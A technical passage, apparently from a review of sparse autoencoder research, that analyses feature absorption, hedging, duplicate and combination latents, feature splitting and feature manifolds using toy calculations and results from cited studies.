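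With two independent children of magnitude 1, each child's atom can contain at most half a unit of the parent before reconstruction errors appear, and with three children at most a third. At the three-child limit, the parent's latent would activate at 1 when the parent fires alone, 0.67 with one child, 0.33 with two and 0 with all three, and the reconstruction would remain perfect. A stronger penalty could increase absorption beyond this limit, because two or more of the three children appear in only about 6 per cent of the parent's firings.

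Mutually exclusive child features should produce the clearest gaps in the parent latent's activation, while overlapping ones should mostly weaken it. If mutually exclusive children cover every case of the parent, the parent latent has no cases left to detect.

### Absorption without an L1 penalty

TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, but absorption can still help them by freeing a latent for another feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues tested BatchTopK on 12 perpendicular features. The parent fired on 40 per cent of samples and the child on 60 per cent of those. The other ten features each fired independently on 15 per cent of samples. With an average of k = 2 active latents, the autoencoder again learned a joint atom for the child and a negative child component in the parent's encoder.

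The limit on active latents in this experiment was slightly too low for the data. An average of 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 features are active per sample, so the planted dictionary would have to leave some of them out. Absorption removes one active latent on the 24 per cent of samples where parent and child fire together, which lowers the average to 1.90. The absorbing dictionary can therefore reconstruct everything within the limit.

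The experiment therefore shows absorption when k is slightly too small, but not when it is correct or too large. With k at 2.14 or more, the planted dictionary could also reconstruct the data perfectly, so reconstruction error alone would give no reason to absorb. The result is related to the mixing in *Sparse but Wrong*, where too low a limit also led to wrong latents, but a parent and child allow perfect reconstruction with fewer active latents, while merely correlated features usually leave some error.

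### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires the parent's latent to have different encoder and decoder vectors, which a tied autoencoder doesn't allow. If the decoder vector is d₁, the encoder vector is also d₁, and its dot product with the activation is 1 whether or not the child is present. No threshold can therefore turn the latent off when the child is present and leave it on when the parent appears alone.

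The joint atom then causes errors with no net benefit. As an encoder vector, (d₁ + d₂)/√2 gives 0.71 when the parent fires alone, so it needs a threshold term of −0.71 to stay off. When both features fire, this term reduces its activation from 1.41 to 0.71. The parent's latent is also on, so together they reconstruct 1.5d₁ + 0.5d₂, with a squared error of 0.5. If the penalty is small enough to be useful, any reduction in it is much too small to offset this error.

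The companion experiments confirmed this at matched width. A tied autoencoder learned all four true features from the same data that had caused absorption in an untied one. A second test placed ten features in nine dimensions, with cosine similarities of about 0.1 in magnitude and an L1 coefficient of 0.03. The untied autoencoder still showed absorption, so a small amount of superposition doesn't prevent it. The tied autoencoder again recovered every feature but no longer reconstructed the data perfectly, because it couldn't adjust its encoder to cancel the interference between overlapping features.

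This loss of accuracy matters more as superposition increases. According to *Broken Latents*, early interpretability work used tied autoencoders, but they fell out of favour after Anthropic stopped using them. Tying also doesn't prevent mixing when a feature has no latent of its own.

### How absorption differs from hedging

Hedging, in which a latent mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent, can affect the same pair of features. The width determines which of the two occurs. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues compare them directly:

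| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What lowers the loss | Less L1 penalty or fewer active latents | Less reconstruction error |
| Latents | Parent and child each have one | Only one of the two features has one |
| Decoder of the parent's latent | Parent only | Parent plus some of the child |
| Encoder of the parent's latent | Parent minus some of the child | Parent plus some of the child |
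| Relation needed | Hierarchy | Any correlation |
| Effect of greater width | More absorption | Less hedging |

In the earlier one-latent example, the parent feature is active on 25 per cent of samples and the child on 5 per cent. Adding a second latent removes the child component from the parent latent's decoder and changes the child component of its encoder from about +0.25 to −1.

The row on hierarchy needs a qualification, because a nearly one-sided dependence can be enough for absorption. The child that fired without its parent 5 per cent of the time didn't form a strict hierarchy with it, but absorption was still complete at the stronger penalty.

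A wider dictionary can replace hedging with absorption. It removes a hedged component by giving the missing feature its own latent, but if that feature is a child, its new latent can absorb the parent. Chanin and colleagues report the same tendency in *A is for Absorption*, where wider and sparser autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B had more absorption.

Superposition can also cause a mismatch between encoder and decoder, so a mismatch alone does not prove absorption. A more specific sign is that the parent latent's encoder has a negative component along a particular child feature, and the child latent's decoder vector contains the parent feature.

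### Children collapsing into the parent

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently from *A is for Absorption*, where the child keeps its latent and the parent loses some of its firings. In *HiPACE*, a single atom for the shared family direction replaces the separate atoms of several children.

The synthetic data have K child directions uᵢ = v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent direction they share. The vectors rᵢ have length one and are perpendicular to v and to each other, so α is the distance from each child to v. Each child fires independently with the same probability, and the parent is present only as part of the children that fire. If k children fire, the activation contains kv plus αrᵢ for each active child.

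Zhang and colleagues replace the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, a fixed cost λ for every active latent regardless of its strength. They then compare two ways to encode k active children:

- One latent per child gives a perfect reconstruction and costs kλ.
- One latent for the family, with activation k, costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²k.

The family atom has the lower cost when λ + α²k is less than kλ, so the boundary is

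λ = α²k / (k − 1).

With α = 0.5 and three active children, the boundary is a penalty of 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At a penalty of 0.5, the family atom has the lower loss, 1.25 compared with 1.5 for separate latents. At a penalty of 0.3, separate latents have the lower loss, 0.9 compared with 1.05. The boundary is 2α² for two active children and approaches α² as the number of active children grows. The family atom never has an advantage when a child fires alone, since one latent can encode that child perfectly.

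A mixed dictionary could use the family atom and atoms for some of the differences rᵢ. Zhang and colleagues show that a mixture using more than one but fewer than k latents never beats both pure options at the same penalty. However, they leave out a dictionary with one atom per combination, like the earlier 15-atom dictionary for four features. It could reconstruct any sample perfectly with a loss of λ, which is lower than either option's whenever two or more children fire. The boundary therefore applies only when the dictionary has no room for these combination atoms or training doesn't find them.

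The paper's main synthetic test covers 30 combinations of K and α², with 64 dimensions, a firing probability of 0.3 and 20,000 samples for each combination. For every sample with at least two active children, the test calculates the loss for both options, then finds the penalty at which the family atom has the lower loss in half of these samples. This penalty was within 6 per cent of the predicted boundary for every combination. Because the test uses the same loss comparison as the derivation, it confirms only that one typical value of k can stand in for the whole distribution. It does not test whether training follows the boundary.

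Trained TopK autoencoders provide more independent evidence. In 12 of 16 settings, they showed the predicted transition to within one step in the number of active latents. In the other four, which all had 16 children, the dictionaries contained both a family atom and atoms for the children's differences. TopK fixes the number of active latents instead of penalizing each one, so this is only an approximate test of the formula. Zhang and colleagues also found related patterns in autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small language model, but the measure they had chosen in advance gave a correlation of +0.41, and they had predicted −0.6 or lower.

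The two meanings of absorption can describe the same dictionary in opposite ways. Suppose every atom is one of the directions v + αrᵢ. Zhang and colleagues would say this dictionary has no absorption because each child has its own atom. An experimenter who had planted v and the rᵢ as separate features would say that every child's latent had absorbed the parent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't predict the missing firings studied in *A is for Absorption*.

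The paper also describes hedging as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder, and it rules out hedging in Pythia-160m because the median cosine similarity between the two was 0.94. But in the toy experiments, hedging changed the encoder and decoder in the same way, while absorption made them differ, so a high similarity is weak evidence against hedging.

### Why MAIS-O43 showed no merging

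The two-feature theorem predicts joint atoms, but none of the 3,500 autoencoders trained on the MAIS-O43 data contained one that met the definition of a merge. The classifier probably didn't miss any merges, because Plascencia had checked it on the exact two-feature optimum.

The saving may also have been large enough for absorption. With the strongest penalty, a nested pair in these data could save around five millionths per sample, several times more than the pair in the four-feature experiment, where absorption was complete. The obstacle was the lack of recognisable features in the dictionary. At full nesting, with the strongest penalty and 256 latents, almost no feature had a closely matching atom, and a child's latent can't absorb a parent if no latent represents the child.

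Plascencia adds that the missing merges don't prove that training failed to find the minimum of its own loss, which differs from the exact-coding loss in the theorem. The paper also lists differences from the smaller studies that did find absorption, including more crowded data and stricter definitions of success and failure.

Only a narrow range of partial absorption can count as a merge in these data. Parent and child magnitudes vary independently between 1 and 2, so the parent can be half as strong as the child. A child's atom can therefore contain at most half a unit of the parent per unit of the child without causing errors. An atom at this maximum has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the child, just below the limit of 0.90 for a merge. With 0.45 units of the parent, the similarity would be 0.91, and the atom would count as neither a merge nor a recovered feature under the protocol.

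## More latents than true features: duplicates and combinations

At matched width (L = N), two independent features aren't absorbed because two latents are too few to give each of the three possible activations (the first feature alone, the second alone, or both) its own latent. An autoencoder with more latents than true features (L > N) can add a third latent for the case where both fire. It can also give two latents to the same feature.

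### Eight latents for four features

Surplus latents produced both a duplicate and a combination in a small experiment in *Broken Latents*. The data had four perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each firing independently on 20 per cent of samples with magnitude 1, and the autoencoder had eight latents. With untied weights and an L1 penalty, four latents represented one feature each. Of the four surplus latents, two died, one duplicated a latent that already represented a feature, and one became a combination latent for features 0 and 1. When both features were present, the combination latent fired and the separate latents for those features stayed off.

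Every true feature has an atom in this dictionary, but the latents for features 0 and 1 each miss a fifth of their feature's firings, so their recall is 0.8.

A tied autoencoder, also with eight latents, learned the four features exactly, and its other latents died. The result was the same when feature 0 became the parent of features 1 and 2, a relation that causes absorption in untied autoencoders. The post did not repeat the hierarchical test with untied weights because untied autoencoders had already failed on independent features. All of these features were perpendicular, so the experiment doesn't show how a wide tied autoencoder behaves under superposition.

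### Why duplicates persist

Suppose two latents have the same atom, d₂, and feature 2 fires with magnitude c. If the first latent has activation x and the second c − x, the reconstruction is c × d₂ and the penalty is λc for any x between 0 and c. If c = 1, for example, activations of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1, or 1 and 0. Shrinkage lowers the total activation by λ/2 however the two latents divide it, so it doesn't favor any split either. Switching one latent off or moving their atoms apart therefore wouldn't lower the loss.

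A tight limit on the number of active latents can make duplicates increase the reconstruction error. Suppose features 2 and 3 fire together at magnitude 1 and a TopK autoencoder has k = 2. If both duplicates of feature 2 fire, the latent for feature 3 can't, which leaves a squared error of 1. With k = 3, all three latents can fire, and the duplicate adds no error. But *Sparse but Wrong* reports that an autoencoder with too many active latents also mixes correlated features.

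Tied weights make duplicates harder to sustain but still possible. Suppose two tied latents share the atom d₂ and have no threshold terms. When feature 2 fires at magnitude 1, each latent has activation 1, so they sum to 2 instead of 1. Threshold terms of −0.5 would lower each activation to 0.5 and make the reconstruction exact. But at magnitude 1.2, the same latents would sum to 1.4 instead of 1.2. Duplicates therefore cause errors in a tied autoencoder when magnitudes vary, but not necessarily when every magnitude is 1, as in *Broken Latents*. If that paper's tied autoencoder had adjustable threshold terms, its lack of duplicates must result from both the loss and the course of training.

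In an untied autoencoder, a duplicate can also turn into a combination latent without the loss ever rising. Two latents for feature 0 can divide its samples, one firing when feature 1 is absent and the other when it is present, without changing the error or the penalty. The second latent's decoder vector can then include a growing amount δ of feature 1 while the latent for feature 1 supplies correspondingly less. The summed activations on samples with both features then fall steadily from 2 to 1.41, as they do in absorption. Duplicates and combination latents may therefore be stages of one process, but the experiment's results cover only the end of training and can't confirm this.

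### A latent for two features at once

The following weights let three latents represent features 0 and 1 with no reconstruction error. The constant b is zero, and the last three columns give the activations.

| Latent | Encoder vector | Threshold term | Decoder vector | 0 alone | 1 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 0 | d₀ − d₁ | 0 | d₀ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | d₁ − d₀ | 0 | d₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
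| Combination | √2 (d₀ + d₁) | −√2 | (d₀ + d₁)/√2 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

When features 0 and 1 both fire, the combination latent's encoder vector contributes 2√2 and the threshold term subtracts √2. The resulting activation of √2 reproduces d₀ + d₁ exactly. When only one of them fires, the encoder vector contributes √2, so the activation is zero. Features 2 and 3 don't change these values because they are perpendicular to d₀ and d₁.

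Features 0 and 1 fire together on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of samples. The combination latent lowers the penalty by about 0.59λ on each of these samples, which lowers the average loss by about 0.023λ per sample. This is about 3 per cent of the planted dictionary's average penalty of 0.8λ. The reduction is small, but no reconstruction error offsets it.

By the same arithmetic, the trained autoencoder had not reached the minimum of its loss. A second combination latent, for features 2 and 3, would have lowered the loss by another 0.023λ, and the autoencoder had dead latents available. But a dead latent receives no gradient from the ordinary loss, so training could not easily use one.

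The fixed magnitudes matter a good deal. If both features fire at 0.8, the weights in the table give the combination latent an activation of 0.85, which supplies only 0.6 of each feature and leaves a squared error of 0.08. That error is larger than the entire penalty on the planted dictionary for that sample, which is 0.016 with λ = 0.01. The combination latent would be right in every case only if it responded to the smaller of the two magnitudes, which one linear map followed by a ReLU can't compute. Data with varied magnitudes and a weak penalty should therefore produce fewer clean combination latents than *Broken Latents* found.

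Tied weights remove the saving for the same reason that they prevent absorption. When both features fire, the combination latent has an activation of 0.71, and the latents for features 0 and 1 can't switch off. The three activations sum to 2.71 instead of 2. The reconstruction contains 1.5 of each feature instead of 1, which gives a squared error of 0.5, so adding the combination latent raises both terms of the loss.

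### Rare features and red triangles

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, made the argument for combination latents before these experiments. The post imagined a network with three features, two common and one rare, and an autoencoder with three latents. The planted solution gives each feature its own latent. But the autoencoder could use one latent for each common feature alone and the third for the two together, leaving out the rare feature. This lowers the penalty whenever the common features co-occur and adds error whenever the rare one fires. Till concluded that the second solution has lower loss overall if the rare feature is rare enough and the penalty strong enough. A reader of the post supplied encoder directions that implement this solution, and they match those in the table above apart from scaling.

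By the formulas given earlier, with all magnitudes at 1 and λ = 0.1, the combination latent reduces the loss more than a latent for the rare feature only if the rare feature fires less than about a sixteenth as often as the common pair fires together. With λ = 0.01, the limit is about 1/170. For a pair that fires together on 4 per cent of samples, the rare feature would have to fire on fewer than 0.25 per cent of samples in the first case and 0.024 per cent in the second. Rare features can therefore lose their latents to combinations when feature frequencies are very unequal, but with a weak penalty this happens only to extremely rare features.

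Adding a fourth latent would let the autoencoder recover the rare feature in Till's example if the two common features always co-occur in the same proportion. If the proportion varies, the extra latent may instead represent a second combination of the common features, in a different ratio. Till therefore doubted that matching the width to the number of true features would work, even if one knew that number.

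A commenter extended the argument to unlimited width and data, where an autoencoder could have one latent for every possible input. This would make both reconstruction and sparsity perfect and leave no structure in the dictionary. Till replied that a one-layer encoder could not stop such latents from firing on neighbouring inputs unless all inputs had equal magnitude. The calculation with magnitudes of 0.8 is a small example of the same problem.

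*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested Till's argument. Its data imitate an example from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in which every object has one colour and one shape, such as a red triangle. A dictionary might hold "red" and "triangle" separately or "red triangle" as one item. In the first experiment, the two features always fired with equal strength, so one could object that the pairs were the true features of that data. Two further experiments varied the data.

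In one of them, the strengths of the two features varied independently, and the autoencoders found the pair directions even more consistently. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the L1 penalty is lower on average with atoms along the diagonals between features than with atoms along the features themselves. The activations on a sample sum to √2 times the larger strength with diagonal atoms, which averages 0.94, and to the sum of the two strengths with feature atoms, which averages 1. A reader's explanation, that the data varies most along the diagonals, can't be quite right for these strengths. The small network had stored x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions and y₁ and y₂ likewise, so the samples fill a square, which has the same variance in every direction.

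In the other experiment, 75 per cent of samples contained only one feature. The autoencoders now found the planted features more often, but still not reliably. By the same calculation, the average activations sum to about 0.63 for the planted atoms and 0.77 for the diagonal ones. The planted dictionary is therefore clearly better under the loss, and the runs that missed it had failed to find the better solution. Till had already remarked in the comments that few of the autoencoders in the first experiment came close to the best solution for their loss.

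Till had proposed an extra penalty on cosine similarity between decoder vectors, to discourage combinations. In these small models it did not help, and one version produced duplicates. Suppose two of four atoms in two dimensions are identical and the other two are perpendicular to them. The absolute similarities between one duplicate and the other three atoms are 1, 0 and 0, a total of 1. To reach a more useful position, the duplicate would have to pass through 45 degrees, where the total is 3 × 0.71 = 2.12, so the penalty keeps the duplicates together.

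One of the post's authors commented that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less often in preliminary runs. Research on dictionary learning, the older field that sparse autoencoders came from, provides much stronger evidence for this.

### Wider dictionaries recover more true features

In *Empirical Study of the Benefits of Overparameterization in Learning Latent Variable Models*, Buhai, Halpern and colleagues (2019) planted 24 directions in 12 pairs, with the two members of each pair only 10 degrees apart. Their learning method resembles a sparse autoencoder whose encoder is calculated from the decoder. It estimates the activations with a linear map, a threshold and a ReLU, then adjusts the dictionary to reduce the squared error. They counted a direction as recovered only if an atom lay within 0.002 of it, or about a tenth of a degree.

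| Atoms learned | Average directions recovered (of 24) | Runs that recovered all 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 19.77 | 17.2% |
| 48 | 23.84 | 88.4% |

The strict threshold matters for this result because an atom halfway between the members of a pair is 5 degrees from each, a cosine similarity of 0.996. At the usual threshold of 0.95, it would have counted as matching both.

Most of their experiments used a different kind of model, the noisy-OR network, in which hidden causes switch on pixels of a small image. With eight true causes and training batches of 1,000 images, the average number of causes recovered on one dataset rose from 5.91 with 8 latents to 7.17 with 16 and 7.32 with 32. Increasing the number of latents to 128 sometimes lowered recovery from its peak, but it always stayed above the level reached with 8 latents.

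Extra latents can also learn structure that is not part of the features. When Buhai and colleagues randomly flipped every fourth pixel in 10 per cent of the images, models with eight latents recovered an average of 4.40 of the eight causes. Adding one latent raised the average to 5.59, and in successful runs an extra latent had learned the noise pattern.

Sulam, You and Zhu (2020), in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, found a similar benefit with a more accurate way of computing activations. They planted 70 random atoms in 50 dimensions, with exactly three active in each sample, and trained dictionaries of 70 to 500 atoms on 300 samples, repeating each setting 20 times. To compute each sample's activations, they picked atoms one at a time, each to fit what remained after the previous ones. Both the error on new samples and the distance to the planted dictionary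 fell as the learned dictionary grew beyond 70 atoms. Both rose again with much larger dictionaries because 300 samples were too few. With more training data, the rise began at larger dictionary sizes.

Like the mean max cosine similarity, Sulam and colleagues' measure of distance can only improve when a dictionary gains atoms. To make the comparison fair, they cut the larger dictionary to the true size by keeping only the 70 atoms used most often across the training samples, with no further training. The reduced dictionary was somewhat worse than the full one but still much closer to the true dictionary than one trained with 70 atoms from the start.

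Selecting atoms by use worked because the atoms fell into two groups. In a dictionary of 100 atoms trained on 500 samples, each atom was either very close to a planted one or clearly different from all of them, and the close ones were used far more. Sulam and colleagues also proved a condition under which the atom most similar to a sample is always one of the good ones. If the good atoms are exact, the condition is

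k ≤ (1 + μ) / (μ + ν),

where k is the number of active features, μ the largest overlap between two planted atoms and ν the largest overlap between a planted atom and a spurious one. For 70 random atoms in 50 dimensions, μ is nearly 0.5 by a rough estimate, and the condition then allows at most two active features. It does not cover the experiment's own three, so the case for this selection rests on the measurements.

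The benefit also appeared with an L1 penalty and with another standard learning algorithm, though it was smaller. It shrank gradually as Sulam and colleagues added noise to the samples.

### More than extra starting points

Extra atoms may help partly because they give training more starting points, so each true feature is more likely to have an atom nearby at the outset. Two findings suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Sulam and colleagues took the atoms that had survived the selection, returned them to their starting positions and trained them again without the others. The result was worse, so the discarded atoms had been useful during training.

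Buhai and colleagues followed individual latents in a noisy-OR run with 16 latents. During the first pass through the data, several latents often competed for the same cause, and it was hard to predict which one would end up representing it. After ten passes, two latents still covered separate parts of one diamond-shaped cause, and one of them covered the whole shape only after another 20 passes.

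The starting-point explanation leads to a proof, but the proof requires an enormous width. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a tied autoencoder without an L1 penalty. The method adjusts each latent's threshold so that the latent fires on a chosen share of the samples. The paper proves that if the autoencoder is wide enough, and the random features are common and strong enough, every feature ends up with a latent whose atom matches it almost exactly.

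The proof requires each feature to have a latent that starts closer to it than to any other feature. Among many random latents, the best match for a feature improves slowly as the number of latents grows. That match must exceed the latent's accidental overlap with all the other features, which requires a width well above N³. The general condition also depends on how strong the features are. With three equally strong features per sample, it again gives a width of about N³, and the required width grows exponentially with the number of features per sample.

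In simulations, Chen and colleagues needed no more than three times as many latents as features. For their 384 features in 100 dimensions, that is at most 1,152 latents, while N³ is about 57 million. They attribute the gap to a simplification in the proof, which makes the latents' outputs so small that each latent trains as if it were alone. In a real autoencoder, the latents share one reconstruction. Once a latent has learned a feature, the remaining error no longer contains that feature, so training doesn't push other latents towards it and they can learn something else.

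This account concerns latents that have not yet reached the feature, so it doesn't rule out the duplicate in *Broken Latents*. If two latents approach the same feature at the same time, each can learn to supply part of the feature's magnitude. The remaining error then contains none of the feature, so it doesn't move either latent toward the feature or away from it.

Rare features were harder to recover even when there were more latents than features. Chen and colleagues used 1,024 latents for 384 features and made half of the features rarer than the others. Recovery dropped significantly when the rarer features fired less than 0.3 times as often as the rest. A version that gave different groups of latents different target frequencies still recovered a fair share of the rarer features when they fired less than a tenth as often.

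*Hiding Data Helps* (Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed that when the data are noisy and the learned dictionary is larger than the true one, minimising the standard objective can fail to recover the planted atoms, however strong the signal. The paper proposes an objective that masks part of the data, for which the true dictionary does become optimal as the signal grows. This result is compatible with the improvement that Sulam and colleagues measured in noisy data, because the theorem is about the best possible solution and doesn't cover what training will find at a moderate width.

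### Removing the surplus afterwards

The studies that favour wide dictionaries mostly measure whether each true feature has a good match, while *Broken Latents* also examines the leftover latents. A wide dictionary can match the true features well and still have poor leftover latents. In the noisy-OR experiments, even runs that recovered every cause usually had surplus latents that were either hardly used or near-duplicates of others. The MAIS-O43 autoencoders with 512 latents also matched more features but contained splits.

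The loss also differs between these studies. Sulam and colleagues allowed three active atoms per sample, exactly as many as the planted dictionary needs to reconstruct everything, so a combination atom could not lower the loss. Under an L1 penalty, a combination atom can lower it. Some of the surplus latents in a sparse autoencoder are therefore there because they reduce the loss, and longer or better training would add more of them.

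Buhai and colleagues cleaned up their noisy-OR models by discarding latents that were rarely active or had only weak connections, and then the less frequent latent in each near-duplicate pair. This left exactly eight latents in all but 255 of the 6,929 runs that had recovered all eight causes. They warned that such a simple filter would probably fail if some true features were much rarer than others. Combination latents make this problem worse, because a combination that fires on 4 per cent of samples looks more important than a true feature that fires on 1 per cent.

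In the eight-latent autoencoder from *Broken Latents*, all true features are equally common, which makes filtering easier. The combination latent fires on 4 per cent of samples, the separate latents for features 0 and 1 on 16 per cent each, and a latent for feature 2 or 3 on up to 20 per cent. Keeping the four most active latents could still include two latents for the same feature and miss another feature. If the duplicate is removed first, the four most active latents match the planted atoms exactly.

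But their encoder vectors would still be wrong. The latents for features 0 and 1 switch off when both features fire, so without the combination latent nothing reconstructs those two features on such samples. The squared error is 2 on those samples, which averages to 0.08 over all samples. Sulam and colleagues avoid this problem because their method recomputes the activations from whatever atoms remain. A sparse autoencoder would need its encoder retrained after the selection. With four latents left for four independent features, the loss would then favour the planted atoms.

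## One true feature divided among several latents

Besides duplicates and combinations, a wide dictionary can contain several latents that split a single true feature. Each latent fires on some of the samples that contain the feature, and together they cover all or nearly all of them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "splitting" in *Towards Monosemanticity*, after training autoencoders of different widths on a small language model. In the autoencoder with 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a code for writing binary data as text. Three latents responded to it in the autoencoder with 4,096, and many more did in the one with 16,384.

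Duplicate latents have the same atom and fire on the same samples, whereas split latents fire on different samples. In absorption, unlike splitting, one latent still represents the parent feature, with exceptions where a child feature is present.

Splitting lowers the loss only if the feature's samples differ in some way that separate latents can capture.

### A parent that never fires alone

Suppose a parent d₀ fires on every sample, along with exactly one of three equally likely children, d₁, d₂ and d₃. All four directions are perpendicular and all magnitudes are 1. The constant b is fixed at zero, because otherwise it could supply the parent without any latent. The four planted features produce only three different activations: d₀ + d₁, d₀ + d₂ and d₀ + d₃. Each has a squared length of 2.

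With a weak penalty, a single latent learns the average of the three activations, d₀ + (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/3. Its cosine similarity with the parent is 0.87, and it leaves a squared error of 2/3. A latent pointing exactly along the parent would leave an error of 1, so this is another case of hedging. Adding latents divides the average into more specific directions:

| Dictionary | Squared error | Active latents per sample | Average sum of activations |
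|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for the average of all three activations | 0.67 | 1 | 1.15 |
| One latent for d₀ + d₁, one for the average of the other two | 0.33 | 1 | 1.29 |
| One latent for each activation | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| The four planted features | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Three latents reconstruct every sample perfectly, with one active on each. Their activations already have the smallest possible sum, so a fourth latent can't lower the loss. At matched width, the autoencoder therefore has one more latent than it needs, and training on this loss wouldn't make the extra latent represent the parent feature.

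The parent's direction, d₀, isn't in the space spanned by the data, because any weighted sum of the three activations that cancels all the children also cancels the parent. The closest direction to d₀ in that space is the average that the single latent learned.

Other recipes produce the same data. An experimenter could plant three features along d₀ + d₁, d₀ + d₂ and d₀ + d₃, with no parent and only one feature firing at a time. Another could plant the average of those three vectors as the parent and each vector's difference from the average as a child. The autoencoder receives the same vectors in every case, so any loss based on reconstruction and sparsity has the same value and cannot identify the planted parent.

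Changing the architecture doesn't remove this limit. A TopK autoencoder with k = 2 can reconstruct the data perfectly with either the planted dictionary or the three joint atoms, so its loss is the same for both. Tied weights, which protected the parent in the absorption experiments, don't help either. A tied autoencoder can reconstruct these data with three perpendicular atoms. The first lies along d₀ + d₁, the second lies in the plane of d₀ + d₁ and d₀ + d₂, and the third is perpendicular to both. The activations of these atoms sum to 1.87 on average, less than the planted dictionary's 2.

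The usual scores don't identify this outcome as splitting. Each joint atom has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent and with one child, so the dictionary recovers none of the four features at a threshold of 0.95. The MAIS-O43 protocol would count three merges and no splits.

### When the parent sometimes fires alone

If the parent fires alone in a share q of its firings, the data contain a fourth activation, d₀ itself. The best four-latent dictionary keeps the three joint atoms and adds one along d₀. The new latent has the right atom but fires only when no child is present, so splitting has become absorption. The latent's recall is q, so if q is 0.2, it misses 80 per cent of the parent's firings.

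*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) similarly describes absorption as splitting with an extra category for whatever belongs to none of the children. It argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, so split latents are not evidence that a network has no hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues call absorption a problematic variant of splitting. In practice, the absorbed parent latent looks like a general detector of the parent, whereas three joint latents don't.

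When latents are scarce, a fourth latent for the parent isn't always worth having. Without it, the three joint latents can all fire weakly when the parent fires alone and reconstruct it with a squared error of 0.25. For small q, adding the parent latent therefore lowers the average error by at most about 0.25q. Using that latent for an unrelated feature of magnitude 1 lowers the error more if the feature fires more than about a quarter as often as the parent fires alone.

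### Strengths that vary

The parent can also be detectable in the data without ever firing alone, if its magnitude varies independently of the child's. If both magnitudes vary between 1 and 2, the samples with child 1 fill part of the plane spanned by d₀ and d₁ instead of a single point, and the same holds for the other two children.

Reconstructing these samples perfectly with at most two active latents requires two atoms in each of the three planes. That would take six atoms if the planes shared none. Four are enough only if one atom lies in all three planes, and that atom must lie on the parent's line because it is the only line the planes share. In this case, matched width and the right sparsity do determine the parent's direction.

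They don't prevent absorption. Each child's atom can still contain half a unit of the parent. On a sample where parent and child both have magnitude 1.5, the activations sum to 2.43 with this absorbing dictionary and 3 with the planted one.

With six latents, each plane can have two atoms of its own, one with twice as much parent as child and the other with twice as much child as parent. The activations on the same sample then sum to 2.24, still with no reconstruction error. This dictionary has the lower penalty but no latent for the parent. The added width therefore splits the parent feature again, even though four latents were enough to identify its direction.

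### Features that are curves or surfaces

Researchers call a planted feature a feature manifold when its value is a point on a curve or surface, such as a circle in a plane, instead of a strength along one direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius 1. As they increased the width, each latent fired on a shorter arc. They call this tiling, and it continued to lower the loss slightly until there were dozens of latents.

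A calculation for evenly spaced atoms shows where the gain comes from. Four atoms, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point on the circle. Their activations sum to 1.27 on average, because most points lie between two atoms. With eight atoms, the two nearest ones can do the same with an average sum of 1.05, and with 24 atoms the average is 1.006. The lowest possible value is 1, so the gain shrinks quickly. (A ReLU encoder can produce the required activations exactly with four latents but only approximately with more.)

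Michaud and colleagues asked when an autoencoder would go on tiling a common feature instead of learning a new one. They assumed that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces, which rules out absorption. The total loss is then

p₁ℓ₁(n₁) + p₂ℓ₂(n₂) + … ,

where pᵢ is the probability that feature i fires, nᵢ the number of latents that represent it, and ℓᵢ(nᵢ) the loss that remains on samples where it fires. The numbers nᵢ must add up to the width L.

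If every feature has a single direction and magnitude 1, a second latent for the same feature does not lower the loss, and the best dictionary again keeps the L most frequent features. For a manifold, however, the second, tenth and thousandth latents may each lower the loss a little more. The best allocation therefore adds latents to a common manifold until the next latent would lower the loss more by representing a new, rarer feature.

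The outcome depends on how quickly feature frequency falls with rank and how quickly ℓ(n) falls with n. Let the frequency of the i-th most common feature be proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and let ℓ(n) be proportional to 1/n^β for every feature. A larger α makes rare features rarer, and a smaller β lets tiling keep producing small gains for longer.

- If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width.
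- If β is smaller than α, it grows only as L^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the number of features found per latent falls towards zero.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features.

One manifold can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues calculated the best allocation of latents when the most common feature is a manifold and every other feature has a single direction, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, the best allocation of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. A rough calculation with β = 0.05 gives the same figure. If the manifold's frequency is set to 1, the 100-millionth latent on the manifold lowers the loss by about 0.05 × (10⁸)^−1.05, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A latent for a single-direction feature lowers the loss by more than that only if the feature is among the 3 million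 or so most common. The simulation allocates latents by formula, so it doesn't show that training would reach the same allocation.

The experiments on single manifolds gave mixed support to the concern. On the surfaces of higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and in six to eight dimensions β was only about 0.05. But when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. The autoencoder apparently learned one latent for the positive direction and one for the negative direction of each axis, and gained nothing from dividing the manifold more finely. With JumpReLU autoencoders, the loss stopped falling at about the same number of latents.

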